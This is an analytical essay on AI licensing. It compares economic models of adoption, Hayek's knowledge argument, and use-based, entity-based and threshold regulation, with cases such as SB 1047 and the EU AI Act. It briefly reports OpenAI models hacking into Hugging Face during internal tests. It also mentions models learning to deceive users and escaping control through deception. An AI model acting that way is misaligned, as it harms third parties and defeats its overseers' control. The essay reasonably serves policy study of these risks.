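Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume an economy with many sectors, in which firms can move from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't go back to the old one, so adoption is partly irreversible. In their main model, society learns about the danger over time, however many firms use the technology.

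Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Each period without a disaster makes the technology look safer, and a sector that has not adopted it yet has nothing to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. A more powerful technology does more damage if it proves dangerous after firms have come to rely on it. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule for every sector, such as one tax rate, helps but is generally not enough, since the damage differs between sectors.

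Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators can learn about harms from actual adoption. Harms stay hidden if people don't use the technology, so waiting delays their discovery as well as the damage. This generally favours faster adoption, so that regulators can find problems sooner and respond to them, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

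In the two-period example, the better choice depends on whether information arrives with time or only from use. If it arrives with time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, waiting works like the perfect test, and with H = 150 it beats release by 9 to 4. If it comes only from use, waiting provides none, and release beats waiting by 4 to 0. The probabilities, benefits and harms are the same in both cases, so economists who agree on all of them can still give a government opposite advice.

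For frontier models, both assumptions are partly true. While a new model's release is delayed, researchers can keep learning from experiments, from models that companies use internally and from older models already on the market. But some things are hard to learn without users, such as how millions of lonely people will behave towards a chatbot over several months. A single country can also wait and learn from use elsewhere, but this fails if every country waits. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states already distorts what regulators learn from one another.

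### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

*Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), by Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani, combines checking a product before its introduction with correcting it later, which critics and supporters of licensing often treat as alternatives. In the model, a company first pays for experiments on an activity whose value is uncertain. As results come in, it either introduces the activity or gives up. After introduction, learning continues, possibly at a different speed, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. The paper compares liability, a regulator's power to withdraw the activity, and a requirement of approval in advance.

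Their results depend on how much the company's activity benefits or harms others. If others gain a lot, the law should protect the company from liability, because liability might discourage it from going ahead. If others gain little, liability is useful because it discourages too much experimentation. Where companies face liability anyway, the approval authority should be lenient.

In the two-period example, suppose H = 150 and the developer collects the whole value of the model but pays for only part of the harm. Testing first is better for society, but the developer does better by releasing at once if it expects to pay for less than two-thirds of the harm. It therefore has a reason to skip a test that works. Full liability would remove that reason. Suppose instead that no test exists, the developer pays for all the harm, and users and the public receive part of the value. Release is worth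 4 to society, but the developer will not release the model if it collects less than about 79% of the value.

Frontier models are hard to fit into this analysis because their effects on other people, both good and bad, may be very large. A developer captures only a fraction of what a good model is worth to its users. The developer could also cause more damage than it could pay for, and liability would then have less influence on its choices. This second problem gives a government a reason to require approval where the gravest harms are possible, even if courts can deal with other harms.

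### The option value of waiting

It can be worth waiting when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". In the example with H = 150, releasing a model yields −10 over the two periods if nobody can ever withdraw it and 4 if withdrawal is reliable, so the ability to withdraw it is worth 14.

ICLE argues against early rules on the grounds that a regulator that acts now loses option value, the chance to learn from the market and write a better rule later. As a precedent, it cites the 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. By ICLE's account, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits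 the policy with helping a large space industry to grow, and says the FAA now has enough flight data to write rules based on evidence.

The precedent is a good example of learning from use, but it also shows its limits. The people who flew without detailed safety rules had read about the danger and agreed to it. People on the ground had not, so Congress kept launch licensing, and the FAA continued to enforce safety standards for the general public. A comparable law for AI might let informed adults try an unproven chatbot, while officials still reviewed a model that could help one user harm thousands of strangers.

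Option value can also favour delaying the release. A company can release a withheld model next year, but it can't recall published weights. Whether delaying release or delaying regulation is more valuable depends on which decision is harder to reverse. Congress could make a mistaken licensing law easier to reverse by having it expire unless renewed, a provision ICLE itself recommends for future AI rules.

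### What goes into H

All of these models require a definition of a defect that does not depend on use. In the example, the defective type and its harm are specified from the start, and use only reveals the defect. The models therefore make the evidential reading precise, but they do not support the conceptual reading.

They also need someone to supply the probabilities. The probability of 0.1 is invented, and any other figure for a new kind of harm would be too. Collingridge rejected this way of deciding for that reason. He thought that people who choose a new technology don't even have a complete list of what might happen, and that assigning probabilities hides their ignorance. Economists call the absence of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, and they have ways to analyse choices under it, but those methods usually still start from a list of possible outcomes.

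Putting a value on H is hard even when the harm is familiar. The example subtracts harm from benefit as if the same people received both, but the benefit may go to an office worker who saves an hour a week and the harm to a family whose son died after months of talking to a chatbot. Weighing one against the other requires a moral judgement that the arithmetic doesn't contain. The example also assumes that a single period of use reveals everything, whereas people may notice a chatbot's rudeness within an hour and its effect on children's learning only after ten years.

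Unlisted harms are the hardest to include. If the commissioners of 1906 had done the same calculation for the motor car, with a careful estimate of the damage from dust, they would probably have concluded that Britain should allow cars and deal with the dust later. Carbon dioxide would not have changed their answer, because it would not have been in H.

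## What regulators cannot know in advance

With more staff, the commissioners of 1906 might have measured exhaust gases as well as dust, but they still could not have learned which families would move to the suburbs once they had cars, because the families did not know yet. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge that experts cannot collect, and several critics of AI licensing build on his argument.

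### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy according to a single plan. He wrote that knowledge of the available resources and of what people want exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. If somebody had all of it, he said, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic.

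Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. His concern was with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house may come up for sale next week. Planners can't get this from statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

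Later writers often call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but can't fully put it into words, though the 1945 essay doesn't use the term. Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), describing competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown" or at least unused. For example, a baker can find out whether a street will support a second bakery by opening one.

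*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates the claim that markets use dispersed knowledge from the claim that they create new knowledge through innovation. An agency can collect some dispersed knowledge. American agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments, and according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Congress designed this procedure partly to collect information that no agency could assemble alone. But comments cannot cover uses that nobody has tried.

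The complaint that regulators cannot know enough in advance is separate from the simpler complaint that they lack technical staff. Dickinson makes both in an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. He cites a 2025 report by Congress's audit office on the government's severe shortage of AI experts. He adds that even an agency with enough experts would not know how users behave, how companies adjust their systems in use, or how companies weigh one aim against another. Higher salaries might fix the shortage, but they would do much less to give regulators this knowledge.

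### Three applications to AI

Dickinson describes a "knowledge-problem paradox" in which governments can use AI to collect and analyse more data than ever, yet still can't obtain the knowledge they would need to write the best possible rules. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand the sensors, how drivers behave in each town, what the roads and weather are like, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people choose. When Dickinson bought a house, he had to decide how much fire insurance to buy, and until he decided, nobody, including him, knew the answer.

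His main example is moderate drinking. Official advice has moved from benefits for the heart, to the risk of cancer, to doubt about any benefit. A draft federal report in January 2025 found that even one drink a day raised the risk of cirrhosis and several cancers. A National Academies review that year associated moderate drinking with more breast cancer but fewer deaths overall. He doubts that legislators can write wise laws about generative AI when a century of interest has not settled the effects of moderate drinking. He would leave such questions to the common law, the general principles that judges adapt case by case.

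The example gives his argument less support than it seems to. He says himself that whether moderate drinking shortens lives is a scientific question, so the example shows that science can be slow even when the knowledge is not local. It also counts against learning from use, because thousands of years of drinking wine have not revealed whether a glass a day is harmful. Governments did not need to answer that question before they banned spirits contaminated with methanol.

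The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, is more hopeful than Dickinson about the paradox. It suggests that AI might predict whether a regulation will work and find ways to improve existing ones. That could help with questions like the one about alcohol, where the data exist but researchers disagree about what they mean. It would help less with habits people have not formed yet.

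The International Center for Law & Economics' 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that neither Congress nor the states can regulate AI effectively. It says that regulators don't know what AI should become and that politicians would turn limited oversight into extensive control. According to a summary by the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, the essay's author, Depp, believes that uncertainty is part of innovation and that better forecasting will not remove it. In a companion post, the Committee comes close to the third premise of the argument against licensing, writing that AI's main capabilities and even its dangers are "often unknown until they emerge through use". The word "often" matters because an authority could still look for dangers that are already known.

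In its comments to the White House science office (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025), ICLE was more willing to let officials act than it was in the essay. It asked existing agencies to use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals. It also wanted officials to regulate only demonstrated market failures, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, because officials need a good deal of knowledge to compare benefits with costs, and a conditional approval is a kind of licence.

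In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written soon after the Senate hearing of May 2023, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But they argue that deciding whether to restrict a use takes other expertise, and that the risks in policing have little in common with those in music or gaming. In their view, an agency responsible for every use would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". They also point out that developers update systems weekly or even daily, which would make many official audits out of date before they were finished.

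Thierer and Chilson would leave AI to existing sector regulators, consumer protection law, the common law and market pressure. NHTSA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can already recall dangerous products. Thierer and Chilson want officials to study each application and concentrate on serious risks that nobody is addressing, which favors regulating uses instead of models. This approach works well when a danger falls within one sector. But a model that can break into computer networks threatens hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and testing for that ability requires the technical knowledge that Thierer and Chilson agree is common to all of AI.

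### How much a licensing authority needs to know

Acemoglu (2023) remarks that for decades people used Hayek's arguments to reject all kinds of regulation, including rules on the release of new products. But in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek aimed his criticism only at planning that replaces competition. He accepted that competition "can bear some admixture of regulation", and that it does not adequately solve many problems caused by people living close together in towns.

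Another passage in the book suits the critics better. Hayek warned against making future developments depend on what particular people know now, since nobody can predict which version of a product will lead to something better. An authority would do this if it told developers how to build their models, but much less if it refused a few models because of a stated danger.

Scholars still dispute whether Hayek meant to condemn only command socialism or milder intervention too. In *The Freedom of the Prices*, Makovi thinks Hayek's idea of the rule of law has implications for regulation today. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wanted formal rules that let people know in advance how the state will act and that are useful to unknown people in circumstances nobody can foresee in detail. A published ban on releasing models with a named capability could come close to such a rule. An agency that judges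 each model at its own discretion does not, and neither does a review with unpublished criteria, such as the American one of 2026.

A licensing official needs far less knowledge than the central planner in the 1945 essay. The planner has to find the best use for every resource, while the official only has to recognise some of the releases that are bad enough to stop. Dickinson's standard is that a law must maximise welfare, which hardly any law does, and the common law he prefers also falls short.

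Dickinson replies that stopping something also prevents benefits that nobody can see. A ban on deceptive deepfakes in elections might also deter a political parody that would have changed some voters' minds, and he says that no one knows which effect is larger. The difficulty is real when the harm and the benefit are of similar size, but it shrinks when the harm is much larger. In the two-period example, testing first was better if the harm H was above 100. An official who knew only that H was between 500 and 5,000 could choose correctly, even after underestimating the benefits by a factor of four. The official would still need a good test and a rough idea of the probability of a defect. If that probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, releasing at once would be better for any H below 1,000.

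### Networks and lonely teenagers

Whether a model can help somebody attack a computer network is mostly a technical question. Security specialists can set up a practice network, give the model tools and see how far it gets. They don't need to know which hospital is running old software this week, although an attacker would. Hayek thought experts might command this kind of technical knowledge, and a government can hire or borrow such experts.

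It is harder to predict how lonely teenagers will use a chatbot. A boy may start by asking for help with chemistry homework and end up talking to it every night because his best friend has moved away. His mother may know about the friend, and his teacher may notice that he is tired, but perhaps neither knows about the chatbot. Researchers can run trials with volunteers, but an average over a thousand teenagers may hide the few who come to harm. Some habits will also form only once the product exists. For this kind of defect, Hayek's argument is a good reason to doubt that an official could write a complete standard in advance.

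Regulators' limited knowledge is not a good reason to trust the market to find the defect. Tin users could learn of a shortage because it raised the price. There is no similar signal when a chatbot harms a teenager, and the company's figures may look excellent if he talks to it for five hours a night. A company that runs the chatbot on its own computers can also store all the conversations in one place, so some of the knowledge about defects is less dispersed than shippers' knowledge of their trade. The company holds that knowledge, which is one reason to make developers supply the evidence, for example in a safety case.

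### Courts and developers have the same problem

A judge knows no more than an agency about how people will use next year's chatbot. Courts do have hindsight, and both sides have a reason to bring evidence. But a ruling also affects companies and users who were not part of the case, and the judge knows little about them.

Developers do not know much more in advance than regulators do, as Altman acknowledged in his testimony. When a company releases one model to a hundred million people, a small group has made a central decision with limited knowledge. Hayek's reasoning would favour many different models and gradual trials over one product for everybody. Uncertainty can also be a reason not to rule out regulation. The Institute for Law & AI made this argument against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, comparing an early decision about who may regulate to furnishing an office building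 before drawing the blueprints.

Trial and error also causes losses that someone has to bear. A shipper who misjudges a cargo loses his own money, so he has a reason to be careful and to stop. When a chatbot harms a user or a stranger, the developer pays only if a court orders it to. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, the first people injured may bear the whole loss. Courts applying the common law that Dickinson recommends would then learn from those injuries without compensating the people who suffered them.

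### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who was also working with OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic agree that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. They still want binding regulation, and propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to find ways to achieve them.

A government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods can keep accidents within that limit. Every car company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. One regulator might demand data from the cars and use machine learning to spot risky driving, while a competitor might use a cheaper method. They would compete on cost and efficiency, since all would have to meet the government's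 limit. Officials would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend or revoke its licence.

This approach uses competition as Hayek recommended, to discover methods that no official could have specified. It also lets elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark think that decision is political, and they criticise European, American and British policy for leaving too much of it to technical standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts.

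The obvious danger is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Those companies pay the private regulator, and a lenient one may attract more clients. Hadfield and Clark cite two past cases as warnings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. The FAA's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported before the crashes. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated.

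Public agencies can be captured too. Dickinson describes how California's legislators rushed through a privacy law in 2018. They used wording from lobbyists and industry insiders because they needed advice from people who understood the business. Private regulators with their own engineers might depend less on the companies for expertise, but they would depend on them for income.

The scheme fits frontier models badly because, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, two or three developers of one kind of AI can't support a competitive market of regulators. It also works best for harms that happen often enough to measure. A government can compare accident rates after a year of driving, but a private regulator with poor methods might go ten years without a catastrophe and keep a perfect record. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could test a drone regulator's methods by trying to break into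 the systems it oversees. Doing the same for frontier models would take skilled technical staff, whom governments struggle to recruit.

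## Regulating uses instead of models

Officials who can't foresee every use of a model could instead regulate each use once someone chooses it. A hospital that reads X-rays with AI would answer to health regulators, a bank that assesses loans with it would answer to banking regulators, and nobody would need permission to release the underlying model. A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", made this proposal. Only some of the supporters' reasons concern the difficulty of defining a defect.

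### The reasons for it

The reason closest to the third premise is that harm depends on context. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, people must specify a setting before they can ask a meaningful question about safety. Engineers already assess other machines this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can predict what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

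Another reason is that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, and no maker can ensure that such a thing never causes harm. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, compared a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use to email a blackmail threat. He concluded that the only way to be sure is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service. A few companies would then hold far more power than everyone else. This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but a licence need not demand one, just as the FDA approves drugs that harm some patients.

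Existing law also defines many harms. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, notes that a person who attacks somebody with a hammer breaks the law, yet no law dictates how companies make hammers. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade likewise apply whether or not the offender used AI. He would rather fund training for prosecutors than write rules for developers. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain if they avoided compliance costs. That interest doesn't make him wrong about fraud, but Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn that laws written for other industries fit new technologies worse as workarounds pile up.

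Finally, people can copy a model's weights, and criminals can ignore a licence. In an earlier post, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the best freely available language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing would gain "a few years" at most. By 2026 they estimated that publicly available models were a few months behind the most capable ones. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* also reports that China's best models are only months behind America's and that anyone can run most of them.

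The copying of models would be a problem for a licensing authority even if it had a perfect definition of a defect. Copying is also a reason to check some models before release, because nobody can recall a model once it has been copied.

### An email and a virus

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a persuasive email telling a shop's customers that a half-price offer ends at midnight and asking them to click a link. The same email could be marketing, if the shop requested it and the link leads to its sale, or fraud, if a thief requested it and the link leads to a page that collects card numbers. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never receives.

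A filter that has only the request to go on must therefore refuse honest and criminal customers at the same rate. If thieves make 100 of every million such requests, a filter that stops half of theirs will also refuse 499,950 honest ones. In general, let *p* be the share of malicious requests, *h* the harm from each and *b* the benefit from each honest one. Refusing every request is better than granting every request only if

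*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With these numbers, the harm from one fraudulent email would have to be about 10,000 times the benefit from an honest one. Few people would accept a chatbot that refuses to write any emails.

Suppose the request is for complete laboratory instructions for making a deadly virus spread more easily between people. A vaccine researcher might have a good reason to ask, but few people do such work, and a developer could check who they are. One wrong answer could kill a great many people. With *h* that large, it is right to refuse anonymous users even if almost all of them are honest. An official can therefore say before release that a model is defective if it gives anonymous users these instructions.

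The virus example supports regulating models rather than uses, unlike the email example. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this conclusion about the virus. They made the familiar point that information about pathogens is already online. They also argued in 2024 that the hard steps were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon, and that most questions along the way would be about general biology. An attacker could therefore split the request into innocent questions. This is a serious objection to relying on refusals, but a weaker one to testing, because examiners can measure how much all the answers together help a beginner.

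Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some exceptions. They consider sexual images of children unacceptable however they are used, and think it is important to align models to refuse requests for them. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think developers may reasonably block all nudity, because refusing everyone has much smaller drawbacks for nudity than for email.

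These exceptions refute the conceptual reading as a claim about every property of a model, but it remains plausible for most ordinary writing. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly replied that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it.

### What officials would do

Under a use-based law, a bank that used a general-purpose model to sort loan applications would have duties set by the banking regulator, such as testing for discrimination and letting applicants appeal to a person. Lawmakers would group uses into tiers by risk, so the bank would have many duties when it used the model for loan decisions but no special duties when it used the model to write a newsletter. If this use of the model broke the law, the bank would be liable as the deployer, the organisation that put the model to that use.

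Howard named health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as areas for such rules, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He would also require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he wants safety checks before certain connections are made. Regulating uses can therefore also involve *ex ante* rules, but these apply to the connection rather than the model's release.

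Regulating uses isn't always less burdensome than licensing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. It defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

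Sorting uses into tiers of risk also requires foresight. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, warns against calling a whole field such as insurance high-risk, because the work ranges from deciding claims to reading scanned text. AI will also create tasks that no legislator has thought of. Legislatures may therefore find a model's risky uses as hard to list in advance as its defects. Liability for harm doesn't require such a list, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

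### Faults that a deployer cannot find

The bank in the example probably reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets its software send requests to the developer's computers. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, API access makes some evaluations difficult or impossible and limits how far a customer can alter the model. The bank can check its loan decisions for bias, but it can't examine the model's inner workings to find the cause.

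For some risks, the deployer is the wrong party to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this and may be the people it deceives.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They support transparency duties for developers, and they want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can examine hundreds of requests from one account, while the model usually has to respond to each request as it arrives. In the email example, the host might notice that one customer has written in the name of forty different shops. The developer can therefore get some of the missing context, but only once people are using the model.

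A flaw in a widely used model can also reach thousands of products at once. Correcting it at the source is easier than asking every deployer to work around it, which is a reason to put duties on the developer. However, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would leave fewer developers, so more products would share each flaw, and an applicant wrongly rejected by one hiring system might be rejected everywhere. A regulator could act on both points by inspecting the few most widely used models while taking care not to reduce the number of competitors.

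Criminals won't file impact assessments, so Perault proposes prosecuting them. Prosecution works better against a local fraudster than against a foreign one or somebody willing to die in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen whatever the criminals attack. For example, email scanners and browser warnings stop phishing messages regardless of who wrote them, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

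The hardest objection to answer is that harm can occur before any regulated use exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts that OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026. This counts against Howard's argument that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Supporters of regulating uses could reply that testing is itself a use, but a rule about testing would bind the developer before release, which is what they wanted to avoid.

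Advocates of rules that apply before models are used think regulators can cover both models and their uses. An article in Lawfare cites aviation, where the FAA approves an aircraft before it flies and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to licensing is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that *ex ante* approaches suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. They consider liability more suitable, but causes are hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development. Resilience also requires action before harm occurs, but officials don't need to know which model will cause the harm.

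*AI as Normal Technology* sorts the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- preparing defences that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- encouraging competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

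Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to be useful whoever is right about AI. The fourth is a gamble. Widely available models would help defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they could make a far more powerful system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives more practical examples. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward experts who report flaws in their software. They could also track dangerous biological materials and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the controls. According to the essay, automated tools have for years outperformed humans at finding some software flaws, and they became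 important for defence even though attackers could download them freely.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on governments, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge have done little. Resilience, they say, needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they accept that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

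This concession matters because defenders gain time only if the evaluation reveals a dangerous ability before release. In 2024 the same two researchers had already recommended that testers look for new methods of attack to provide early warning. They disagree with supporters of licensing more about whether an official should be able to stop a release because of a test result than about whether tests can find danger.

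### Brussels and Sacramento

In 2023, European legislators had to choose whether to regulate models or their uses. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by use. Parliament's version added duties for the developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, which called for the act to regulate applications rather than the technology as such. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers.

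Against the three governments' wishes, negotiators agreed in December to keep the tiers of use and add binding duties for models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". For example, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Article 55 requires developers of those models to report serious incidents. But the act doesn't require developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, so Europe regulated models without adopting the policy criticized in the argument about defects.

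A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off models they controlled and submit safety plans to the attorney general. The plans had to address "critical harms", meaning certain events with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill specified the outcomes to avoid without listing the faults that might cause them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

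Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored whether anyone used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

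Newsom's complaint about settings clearly supports regulating uses. His complaint about size concerns how the bill selected models, and a better way of selecting them would address it. Casper and colleagues cite the veto as an example of demanding evidence before acting. That fairly describes part of his message, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He didn't say that nobody could define a dangerous model in advance.

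His worry about size soon looked reasonable. OpenAI introduced o1 in the month of the veto, and it improves its answers by spending more computation on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but that SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would apply the rules to companies instead. Their entity-based regulation might cover a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They compare this with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs seldom change this way after they leave the factory, so regulating them one by one makes more sense.

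| Approach | What brings a company under the rules | What the rules may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A property of its model, such as the computation used in training | Capable small models, stolen secrets |
| Use-based | A particular use, such as deciding on loans | Harm during training or testing, faults the deployer can't find |
| Entity-based | A feature of the company, such as its research spending | Dangerous models from smaller companies |

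Entity-based rules avoid several problems of definition. Officials needn't decide whether an update makes a new model, or whether a failed training run counts towards a computation limit. They can require a company to guard its secrets, vet its staff and report regularly on what it finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous property triggered the rules, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

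But regulating uses still requires a definition of a defective model. A company that must report "dangerous new propensities" has to decide what is dangerous, and a regulator has to judge whether the company left something out. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure to the constant oversight that nuclear plants receive. If the rules require only disclosure, officials can start without a definition and develop one as they learn. If officials may also refuse a release because of what a model can do, they need a standard, as a licensing authority does.

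A company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, though courts can treat related firms as one. The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers. This is pressing because freely available models are now only months behind the best ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond making infrastructure harder to attack.

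Ball returned to the subject of licensing in April 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. He argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body to manage. He also argued that such a body would hold too much power, and that both the industry and its opponents would press it for favourable decisions. The variety of risks is a weaker objection to a body that reviews only a few named dangers, and Ball himself singles out cyber-attacks, biological weapons and long-range autonomous systems as the most serious. Political pressure would be a problem even for a body with a narrow task.

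He would instead have companies disclose more about these dangers, fund specialised government testing, and let private organisations inspect developers to check their claims about safeguards. An inspector doesn't need a general definition of a defect to check a company against its own claims, but a company could pass by claiming very little.

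## Advance rules that do not need a full list of defects

Ball wants governments to concentrate on a few grave dangers, and many people who favour stricter rules than he does agree. Their main reply to the argument about defects is that a rule can bind a developer before release without listing everything that might be wrong with the model. A hotel must have alarms and fire exits before it opens, even though no inspector knows which guest will start a fire. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because fire inspectors can draw on a long record of hotel fires. The strength of the reply depends on how much officials would still have to know, which varies considerably between kinds of rule.

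### Thresholds for a few severe harms

Officials can name a handful of harms that almost nobody would accept, and require safeguards once a model becomes able to cause them. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of this approach in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks. Their examples of dangerous abilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyber-attacks, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and escaping human control through deception.

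The developer would test for such abilities during and just after training, and outside experts would check the results. A fixed rule would then tie each result to a form of release.

| What the assessment finds | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school questions about biology | Release without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person does but has no new ideas | Release with close monitoring and limits on who may have the weights |
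| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with safeguards, such as checks on users' identity |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that designs a pandemic virus and orders its manufacture | No release, and perhaps deletion |

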